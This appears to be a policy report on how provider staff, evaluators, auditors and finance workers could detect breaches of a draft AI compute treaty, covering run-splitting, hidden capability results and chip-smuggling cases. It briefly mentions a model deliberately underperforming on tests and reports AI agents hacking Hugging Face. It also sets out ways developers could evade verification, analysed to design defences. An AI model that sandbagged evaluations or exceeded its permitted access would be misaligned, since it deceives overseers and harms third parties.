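Software might help cloud provider staff tell what type of job a customer is running. This is called workload classification, and it uses outside measurements to estimate the type without reading the code or data. The main types are training, inference and non-AI computing. Training has a regular rhythm that power meters and network switches can pick up, while inference activity depends on when users send requests.

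Ansari reports 95% accuracy for this method, using classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a university computing cluster. Providers already have the power and network measurements that these classifiers used, but only some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are.

The figure's relevance to a treaty is limited. Ansari says that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs. Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Seferis and Fist add that the public datasets aren't representative of the largest training runs, so a classifier's training data may include nothing like the job it is supposed to detect.

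Even a true accuracy of 95% would produce many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a month, 100 of which are training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five in six alarms would be wrong. Staff would have to review all 590 flagged jobs, and most of the 95 actual training jobs would presumably be legal.

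Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss less training. Their classifier compares each job with fixed limits for total computing, speed and traffic between servers, rather than learning from examples. It labels a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them as "potentially training", which may get a closer look. They argue that disguising a job doesn't help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing and traffic that the real work needs.

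This argument seems right for very large runs but weaker for small ones. Seferis and Fist had the 2023 executive order's legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP in mind, and suggest flagging single jobs from about 10^24, a hundred times lower. Applying the same margin to the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 would mean flagging jobs from 10^22, which is about 6,900 chip-hours, or a week on 41 H100s. A provider would flag a great many ordinary customers, and somebody would have to ask each of them what they were doing.

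### When no single provider sees the whole run

A customer could also split up a run so that no part looks large. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the offence of breaking a large bank transaction into small ones to stay under a reporting limit. The parts might run one after another, each continuing to train the model from the last one, or at the same time in different places. Either way, the customer could use several accounts or providers.

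Suppose the customer divides the same 10^24 FLOP run equally among four providers. Each provider bills about 174,000 chip-hours, well under the 281,000 needed for 10^24 FLOP even at full speed. A careful billing clerk at any of the four would conclude that the customer hadn't broken the cap, which would be true of that provider's machines alone. The support engineers and account managers at each provider would know only about a training job of legal size. The customer's own engineers, who have to move the model between providers, would know about the whole run, as might whoever paid all four invoices.

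A paper by Seferis and Fist at AAAI, a large annual AI conference, argues that a training run split into smaller jobs across providers can be detected if the providers pool their records. Providers would verify who their customers are and report large jobs to a central body, using code numbers in place of names. The central body would add up each customer's jobs over time and check whether jobs running at the same time exchange data. A normal training run sends almost nothing to the outside world, so two jobs that look like training and keep exchanging data are suspicious even if both are small.

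Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a finished model within about 18 months. They would count their method as a success if evading it stretched this to three years or more, since the rest of the field would have moved on by then. That standard is sensible for a company that wants to compete, but a treaty meant to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing would need a stricter one.

The paper's argument rests on assumptions, and the method hasn't been tested there on real records. One assumption is that fewer than ten cloud providers can handle training at the largest scale. This no longer holds at 10^24 FLOP, since Solar Open passed that mark on 480 chips in SK Telecom's cloud. At that threshold, the central body would need reports from many more companies, including some in countries with little interest in helping. Seferis and Fist think getting governments to cooperate is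 the main difficulty. They also say the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model almost independently, because the traffic that reveals such training would disappear.

Any further step depends on the identity check. If the four accounts belong to four companies with different names, the central body sees four small customers and has no reason to add up their usage. People would have to find out that one parent owns all four, most likely the account managers who signed the contracts. Ansari describes customer checks that would collect the real owners, key staff and purpose of each company that rents a large amount of computing. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal limit. This would need no access to code or data, and would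 make the billing clerk's calculation routine.

### A law that makes staff ask

Until November 2026, most providers had little legal reason to ask these questions. The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore legally rent time on the same chip in a foreign data center, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley.

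A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or certain other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

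Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the rule's details, most of which give someone at the provider something new to check. Account managers used to need only a customer's name and means of payment, but now they have to find out where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Staff who track capacity have to add up the computing power used by customers the rule covers, including at "linked" data centers, which share work over a network as if they were one site. The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive, so staff can't rely on a satisfactory answer from last year. Data centers that already supplied these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

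*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is using the chips for. Providers don't record this, so they would probably ask the customer for a written statement.

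If cloud customers had to declare what they were running, provider staff could compare the declaration with what they see. Without a declaration, a support engineer who reads an error log from a language-model training run has no reason to find it suspicious. If the customer has declared a recommendation system, the same log contradicts the declaration, and the engineer can recognize a possible breach without having seen the treaty. American rules had already started to put this sort of duty on chip users. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, made some licenses for chip exports to China conditional on the recipient screening its own remote users.

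Under a legal test based on knowledge, a company that needs a license only if it knows what a customer is doing may prefer that its staff not find out. American export law generally tries to prevent this by counting awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and by treating deliberate ignorance as a sign of that awareness. A support ticket could then become evidence against the provider as well as the customer. Compliance staff would therefore have a strong reason to act on the ticket, but a less honest manager would have a reason to tell engineers to put less in writing.

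The rule restricts who gets computing power but doesn't limit what anyone trains. A data center that rents 750 H100s to a Chinese company stays below the threshold, but at Llama 3's rate those chips would pass the draft treaty's cap in 39 days. A provider could comply fully without asking whether a job was training, how many FLOP it used or whether the customer was renting chips elsewhere. A treaty that relied on provider staff would have to make them ask these questions and assign someone to compare the answers from different providers.

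## Concealed capability results: what researchers and evaluation staff know

A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours but can't tell from them what the finished model can do. That takes testing, and the people who run the tests usually work for the developer. If a treaty lets developers test their own models and declare the results, a developer could hide a worrying result, and only one small team might know.

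No developer has yet had a treaty obligation of this kind, but people with inside knowledge have disputed companies' claims about their models. A self-described Huawei employee disputed where a model came from, a former OpenAI employee disputed which model Microsoft was testing on the public, and outside evaluators disputed how Anthropic worded its findings.

### Huawei and the origin of Pangu

In mid-2025, the Chinese company Huawei published a language model called Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download. A group called HonestAGI compared its parameters with those of Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. The group found a correlation of 0.927, while comparisons of similar models usually stay below 0.7, according to *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. HonestAGI concluded that Huawei hadn't trained the model independently.

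Someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team then posted a long account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The writer alleged that a group inside Huawei, the Small Model Lab, had repeatedly taken the parameters of competitors' finished models and presented the result as its own work. It had allegedly done this with Qwen 2.5 and later with DeepSeek-V3, which gave it a model of 718 billion parameters. The writer said another unit, with worse access to computing power, struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The writer admitted having heard the most damaging detail only from colleagues, who said the Small Model Lab deliberately trained on dirty data to wash out traces of Qwen.

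Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the allegation in July 2025. It said the model was not made by further training another company's model, but acknowledged using some open-source code from elsewhere, which it described as common practice. The dispute never got much further in public. The anonymous author gave an account but no files, and a high correlation can't prove copying unless people know how often independently trained models correlate that highly.

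Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a false claim about a model's origin could hide a violation. Suppose a lab declares a training run from scratch of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal with approval because it is under the cap of 10^24. If the lab actually started from DeepSeek-V3, the run counts as post-training and uses five times the separate cap of 10^23. The resulting model would have taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, seven times the declared figure.

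An engineer on a training run could fairly easily prove whether it started from scratch. The settings file that launches the run names any file of existing parameters to load. Anyone on the team who saw the start of the chart of the model's error during training would also know. A new model guesses almost at random, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens its error starts near the natural logarithm of 150,000, or about 12. A model that already knows a language starts far lower, typically around 2.

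The Pangu author apparently belonged to a different team and relied on colleagues' accounts for some of the claims. But rival teams have reason to look closely at another team's sudden success, especially if they are competing for the same chips. They also have reason to exaggerate, so a verifier would want the settings file.

### A GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to approve new models before the public used them. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. In 2022, Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that the board had never approved the test and had learned about it from reports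 that Bing was behaving strangely towards users.

Microsoft's spokesman denied this, saying that the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed them first. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed more than 250 people for a book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also reported the unapproved test, as AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* notes in its list of cases.

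Kokotajlo was right, although some of the story came from other people and the employees could only say which model they believed was in use. The people with first-hand knowledge were presumably the Bing engineers who sent users' queries to the model, the OpenAI staff who had supplied it, and the board members whose approval nobody had asked for. The engineers could have pointed to server logs, which normally record which model answered a query, and the board could have checked its minutes.

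This breach is much easier to prove than most concealed results because nobody had to judge how capable or dangerous GPT-4 was. It was enough to compare the date the test started with the date it was approved, and the approval was missing. As in the Azure case, whoever drafted Microsoft's denial may not have asked the right engineers, so a verifier should ask for the log instead of the company's position.

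### What METR read at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a risk report that covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. AI that helps build stronger AI could make progress too fast to oversee. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

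Anthropic also shared a private version with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

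According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

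This doesn't by itself contradict Anthropic's public statement. Anthropic was describing the effect of AI assistance, while METR measured the total change in pace and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.8. Also, METR's estimate is for October, while the August report covered models from July.

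METR's complaint about the August report is more about what Anthropic's own figures implied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, thought the threshold had been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

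Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR thought the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

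Anthropic's reason is serious, and the same problem would come up constantly under a treaty. The details that prove how fast a lab is progressing may also help other labs catch up, so publishing them could speed up the race that the treaty is meant to slow. A verifier that can read evidence without publishing it would solve part of this. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty body passes everything to both Washington and Beijing, the readers an American lab would worry about.

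METR's staff had access and recognized the gap between the two versions. They could tell the public about the gap but couldn't show most of the evidence for it. The Anthropic employees who worked on both versions knew of the gap before METR did, as did anyone who read the private text in August and then saw the public one.

### Hiding a result without inventing one

None of these cases required anyone to fabricate a number. A developer can conceal what its model can do in several less conspicuous ways, and different people would notice each one.

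The simplest way to conceal a capability result is to withhold it. AIWI's case list includes a related example from OpenAI, where employees said the company had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. At least two researchers quit. Researchers notice quickly when their work is never published, but someone who runs a safety test may not expect the result to be public. An evaluator who reports a bad result to a manager has no reason to suspect concealment until the declaration comes out without it, and may never see the declaration.

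A developer can also delay the discovery of dangerous capabilities until after release by shortening its safety tests. AIWI records that in April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days. Testers of an earlier model had discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month window. If a treaty required labs to declare all known results on the day of release, a lab that tested for five days could truthfully declare that it had found nothing. Its evaluators would know that the window was too short, but they would have to argue from experience that more time would have revealed something.

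Weak test methods can also hide a capability, even when testers aren't short of time. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts. If the testers let it try five times, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that it will fail every time, and the developer can declare that the model didn't succeed. With fifty attempts, that chance falls to about one in 200. Testers can also leave out tools that a real user would have, or test an older version of the model, as OpenAI did with some of its models, according to AIWI's summary of the Financial Times report. The evaluator who runs the test can see all of these choices, but someone reading the results can't see most of them.

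Some evaluators use weak methods without intending to deceive anyone. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities, because it needed harder tasks. When a model reaches the top of a test's scale, testers can establish only that it is at least that capable. A company that reports the score without mentioning that the test couldn't measure any higher has still misled people.

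The last method is selective description, in which the published facts are true but chosen to give a better impression. Anonymous Meta engineers alleged in 2025 that the company had submitted a specially optimized version of its Llama 4 model to a benchmark rather than the one it released to the public, according to AIWI. Under a treaty, a developer might instead submit a weaker version to conceal its model's capabilities. The researchers who prepared that version would know its purpose.

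The table estimates what each kind of employee would notice, judging from these cases.

| How the developer hides the result | Evaluator who ran the test | Team lead | Researcher on another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds it | Knows the result, but must see the declaration to notice the gap | Knows the result and probably who decided to leave it out | Hears about it at most |
| Delays it | Knows when the test finished; may blame an ordinary backlog | Knows the deadline and the reason for missing it | May be using the model before anyone has declared it |
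| Uses weak methods | Knows the number of attempts, the tools and the model version | Knows the time and staff allowed for testing | May find that the model can do something the declaration rules out |
| Describes it selectively | Recognizes the numbers and sees which are missing | Often reads or edits the drafts | Notices only a large clash with daily experience |

Evaluators are the best witnesses to weak methods, and team leads to the decision behind them. A lead is also more likely to have taken part in that decision. Ordinary researchers usually know little about the tests, but they use the models all day and can say when a declaration looks wrong. (A model that deliberately underperforms in tests could mislead all of them, the evaluators included.)

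### Models that only staff can use

Developers often use a new model for weeks or months before they release it, and some models never go on sale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models and another on reviewing a model before employees use it. If a treaty required test results only at public release, a developer could get most of the research benefit of a powerful model without ever reporting its results.

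Leaving out unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast capabilities are improving. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace did not lastingly change. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, to place public and private models on one timeline.

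A treaty could usefully require developers to declare this date. Nearly everyone at the company knows roughly when they got access to a new model, and one saved announcement would contradict a false date. Staff could recognize a false date without seeing the test results or having an opinion about risk. They also form a strong impression of what the model can do, but only a weak one of what that means for the company. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The company may not speed up as much, because someone who finishes an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

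A developer could reduce the number of witnesses by giving the model to only a few people. But it would lose much of the benefit, because a model that writes code for twenty engineers speeds up a company less than one that writes code for everyone. At Anthropic, Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's products, according to Benzinga. A lab in that position would lose a lot by keeping its best model secret from its staff. It would lose less if a small team ran many copies of the model as automated researchers, since the work would go on without the rest of the staff.

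### Honest disagreement

An employee who reports that a company has understated its model's abilities may only have lost an honest disagreement with colleagues. Capability is partly a matter of judgment, and the Anthropic assessment shows how widely people can differ. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and METR said that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't have surprised it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the debate.

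Informed people can draw opposite conclusions from a single public number even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from this that AI had plausibly more than doubled researchers' output. He reasoned in part that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work couldn't go any faster, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that the other half wasn't such a hard limit. A reader objected that easier coding lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa noted that others at METR also disagree with him.

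So a report that "the company's risk assessment is too low" proves very little. Reports about the facts behind an assessment are much stronger evidence, and there are usually plenty of such facts. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, which argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the evidence Anthropic presented was inadequate to support it. Part of the problem was a survey of employees about what the model could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that the survey had 16 respondents and that most of the automated tests were already too easy to be informative. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a no.

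The employee who left a question blank in the 16-person survey could have spotted the error in the published count by remembering that they hadn't answered. METR and Anthropic could reasonably disagree about whether a survey that small is good evidence, but not about whether that person answered. The mistake was small and didn't change the conclusion, but an insider could prove a deliberate one in the same way.

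The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" is defensible as the company's best guess, because its central estimate was just below two and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public sentence left out that the company also considered a factor of 2 or more plausible. A verifier who obtained both versions could prove the omission, but probably not a false declaration. The gap between an indicator of 1.97 and a limit of 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's measurements.

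A treaty can partly address this by requiring developers to declare specific test results. If a developer declares only that a model "does not pose a serious risk", an insider can dispute that only as an opinion. If the developer must declare the score on each test, the version tested, the number of attempts and the range of its estimate, an evaluator who remembers the real details can recognize a false entry. The treaty could also require developers to report when it becomes plausible that a model crosses a limit, even if the best estimate is still below it. People could still disagree about the risk, but they would be able to check the figures.

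### Records that would settle a dispute

The most useful record is the test log. A good one lists every attempt, with the date, task, settings and model version, and includes the model's full output. If a lab declares that its model succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts and the log contains 31 successes, the log shows that the declaration is false. It can also expose weak methods, such as stopping after five attempts or never giving the model a web browser.

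Logs are of little use if nobody can tell which version of a model they describe. Developers save many versions during training, and the name on a declaration may cover several of them. Engineers can identify a version exactly with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. If the hash in the test log differs from the hash of the released model, the lab tested a different version. An engineer could have settled the dispute over the Bing test in India with a similar check, comparing the version in the server logs with OpenAI's list of models.

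To detect selective description, a verifier needs dated drafts, so they can compare what the technical team wrote with what the company declared and see what was removed and when. Outsiders have occasionally been able to make this kind of comparison. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would not. Edits don't prove bad faith, because lawyers and managers cut reports for many reasons. But if an early draft includes a test result that the declaration needed and the final version omits it, the company should explain why.

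An evaluator could leave these files at the lab and give a verifier only the number and date of a test run. The verifier could then ask the lab for the log, and failing to produce it would look suspicious. The lab could forge a replacement, but this would be detectable if developers had sent the verifier a hash of each log on the day of the test. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but an altered log wouldn't match it. Evaluators would still have to report tests that the lab never registered, because the verifier would have no hash for them.

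Taking documents out is also dangerous for the insider. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and gave it news articles to work out who had seen the leaked information. Reporting a run number that the whole evaluation team could have seen is safer than handing over a draft that went to six people, because more people could have been the source.

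### Auditors with inside access

Outside auditors are becoming a new kind of insider at AI companies. In September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose four commitments include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the signatories have since agreed to deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an auditor and set up an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and President Trump has called the commitments "morally binding", which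 doesn't imply legal force.

Auditors have some advantages over employees. They work for someone else, they expect to look for discrepancies, and they may read both the internal analysis and the public declaration, which few employees do. Those who audit several companies can also recognize when one company uses an unusually weak test.

But they see only what the company shows them, and the METR reviews give an idea of how much that varies. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview, plus a few tests of its own over ten working days. For its November assessment, METR saw far more internal data, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Partway through,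 Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on that, so the public doesn't know what the check would have found.

The contract also determines what an auditor can say afterwards. Anthropic could edit the text of the September evaluation, although METR approved the final version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto an October review entirely, but it made no redactions. By November, METR could announce that Anthropic had removed something and say whether METR's findings depended on it. This helps a verifier, who would know that something was missing and could investigate. Article X of the draft treaty would override contractual limits on disclosure if the auditor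 reported a breach.

Auditors can also have financial and career conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the work. One member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admitted that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies. The auditors that companies hire under the accord will presumably be paid, which would give them another reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

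They will also depend on employees who know where the awkward results are. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after signing the accord. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion article by three critics of the company, describes what each had been doing. Tomek Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an OpenAI IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep the written reasoning of AI models understandable to people.

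OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. None of them has accused OpenAI of concealing a capability result, so the case is not evidence that it did. But every auditor needs somebody at the company in a role like Korbak's, and the people in that role will want to know in advance what they may share. A treaty could settle that by giving auditors a full list of evaluation staff, letting them choose whom to interview, and protecting anything an employee tells them as a report to the treaty body.

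## Falsified compute declarations: what finance, sales and procurement staff see

A false declaration about chips should be easier to expose than a false test result, because a company that buys chips has to record them anyway to pay suppliers, work out its taxes and report to investors. Buyers, accountants, sales managers and compliance officers keep these records. Few of them ever see a model or a test log, but many could tell that a party had declared too few chips, or the wrong owner or location, if they saw the declaration.

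How well this works depends on what finance, sales and procurement staff do when records are false. Two fraud cases give some idea, although neither involved a treaty.

### The Supermicro prosecution

On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly had many of the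 servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without an export license.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes only Sun's guilt. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial is set for March 2027. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro itself. The table lists the defendants' alleged misstatements, none of which has been proved against Liaw or Chang.

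| Alleged false statement | How they supported it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Company-1 would use the servers itself | Purchase orders, false documents and messages | Supermicro staff who approved the sales |
| Company-1 had enough data center space for them | False lease agreements | Supermicro's compliance team |
| The servers were still in Company-1's warehouses | Non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes | Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and a US Commerce Department officer in December 2025 |
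| Sun was "Michael", from Company-1's law firm | Sun answered the officer's questions in person | The same Commerce Department officer |

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. The indictment, quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, also accuses the defendants of pressuring compliance staff to approve shipments.

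Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to do the first inspection. Sun planned for about 100 people to set out the replicas before the second, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors say Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere at the time, enjoying entertainment Company-1 had paid for.

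If the allegations are true, the compliance staff recognized the warning signs but received fake evidence when they asked for proof. They could raise their doubts only inside the company, where a co-founder running the alleged scheme could overrule them. A treaty would have to give people in that position a way to report doubts outside the company, even without proof.

Finance staff had much less reason for suspicion. Company-1 did order and pay for the servers, so the orders, invoices and revenue would all have matched. It had become Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer, with $99.7 million in revenue over one quarter according to CRN, or a full year according to Gerut. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that its accounts were unreliable. This is compatible with the indictment, because the alleged lie was about who ended up with the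 servers, which a seller's accounts don't record. The company also disciplined or dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, but didn't say what they had done.

In an earlier review in 2024, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to get around the rules, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors say the scheme was already running by then.

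Someone thinking about cost might have questioned why servers would sit in boxes. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes another smuggling case, in which prosecutors say a group tried to order 750 servers for $170 million in 2023, or about $227,000 each. At that price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $480 million. If they last five years, their owner loses about $8 million a month by leaving them in a warehouse, which few honest companies would do for long. A power bill would also have been a better test than a lease, because replicas in boxes don't use electricity.

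### How WorldCom's auditors found the false assets

WorldCom was one of the largest American phone companies. Its biggest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. A company subtracts fees like these from its profit immediately, but it records equipment as an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it. From early 2001, WorldCom's finance staff moved part of the line costs into the asset accounts every quarter, on the orders of Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer. They moved $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002, more than $3.8 billion in all, so the company reported profits when it was losing money.

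The discovery began with Kim Emigh, a WorldCom financial analyst in Texas who had objected to orders to book labor costs as capital spending and was later let go. In May 2002, a local newspaper told Emigh's story, and an employee in WorldCom's property accounting department sent the article to the internal auditors. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, then moved up an audit of capital spending.

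The auditors then worked through the following steps:

1. They asked for the company's total capital spending and received figures that didn't agree. A finance director explained the gap as "prepaid capacity" but couldn't say what that meant.
2. They asked the property accountants, who look after the asset records. The accountants said the entries had come from the general accounting department, so the people responsible for the assets hadn't created them.
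3. Gene Morse, one of the auditors, traced the entries through the accounting system. The money had started as line costs and passed through several accounts before it turned up as assets. By early June, Morse had found about $2 billion.
4. They looked for the documents that normally support a purchase, such as an approved request and a supplier's invoice, and found none.
5. On 17 June, Cooper and a colleague asked Betty Vinson, the accounting manager who had made many of the entries, for the support. Vinson admitted having none. The controller, David Myers, admitted the same later that day.

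Sullivan had asked Cooper to postpone the audit. The board fired Sullivan on 25 June, and WorldCom announced the false entries that evening.

The WorldCom auditors needed no knowledge of phone networks, because they were comparing assets with the paperwork that should have come with them. A verifier's accountant could do the same with a cluster, but would have to work in the opposite direction. WorldCom's books listed assets that didn't exist, so the auditors could start from the books and look for the invoices. A party that hides chips leaves real equipment out of its declaration, and probably out of its books too. Checking every chip on the declared list would only confirm that those chips exist. The verifier has to start from the payments and deliveries, and check whether every chip that somebody paid for is on the list.

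### The records a cluster leaves

The table shows the records a large, ordinary company would keep, based on common accounting practice. Job titles vary, and one person may do several of these jobs at a small firm.

| Record | Who checks it, and against what | False declaration it could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | A buyer in procurement, against an approved budget | Fewer chips than the party ordered, or a weaker model |
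| Supplier's invoice | An accounts-payable clerk, against the purchase order and delivery note | The wrong number, type or purchase date |
| Asset register | A fixed-asset accountant, against invoices and occasional physical counts | Chips left out, or listed at the wrong site |
| Depreciation schedule | The same accountant, against the date each machine went into use | Chips declared as scrapped or still in storage |
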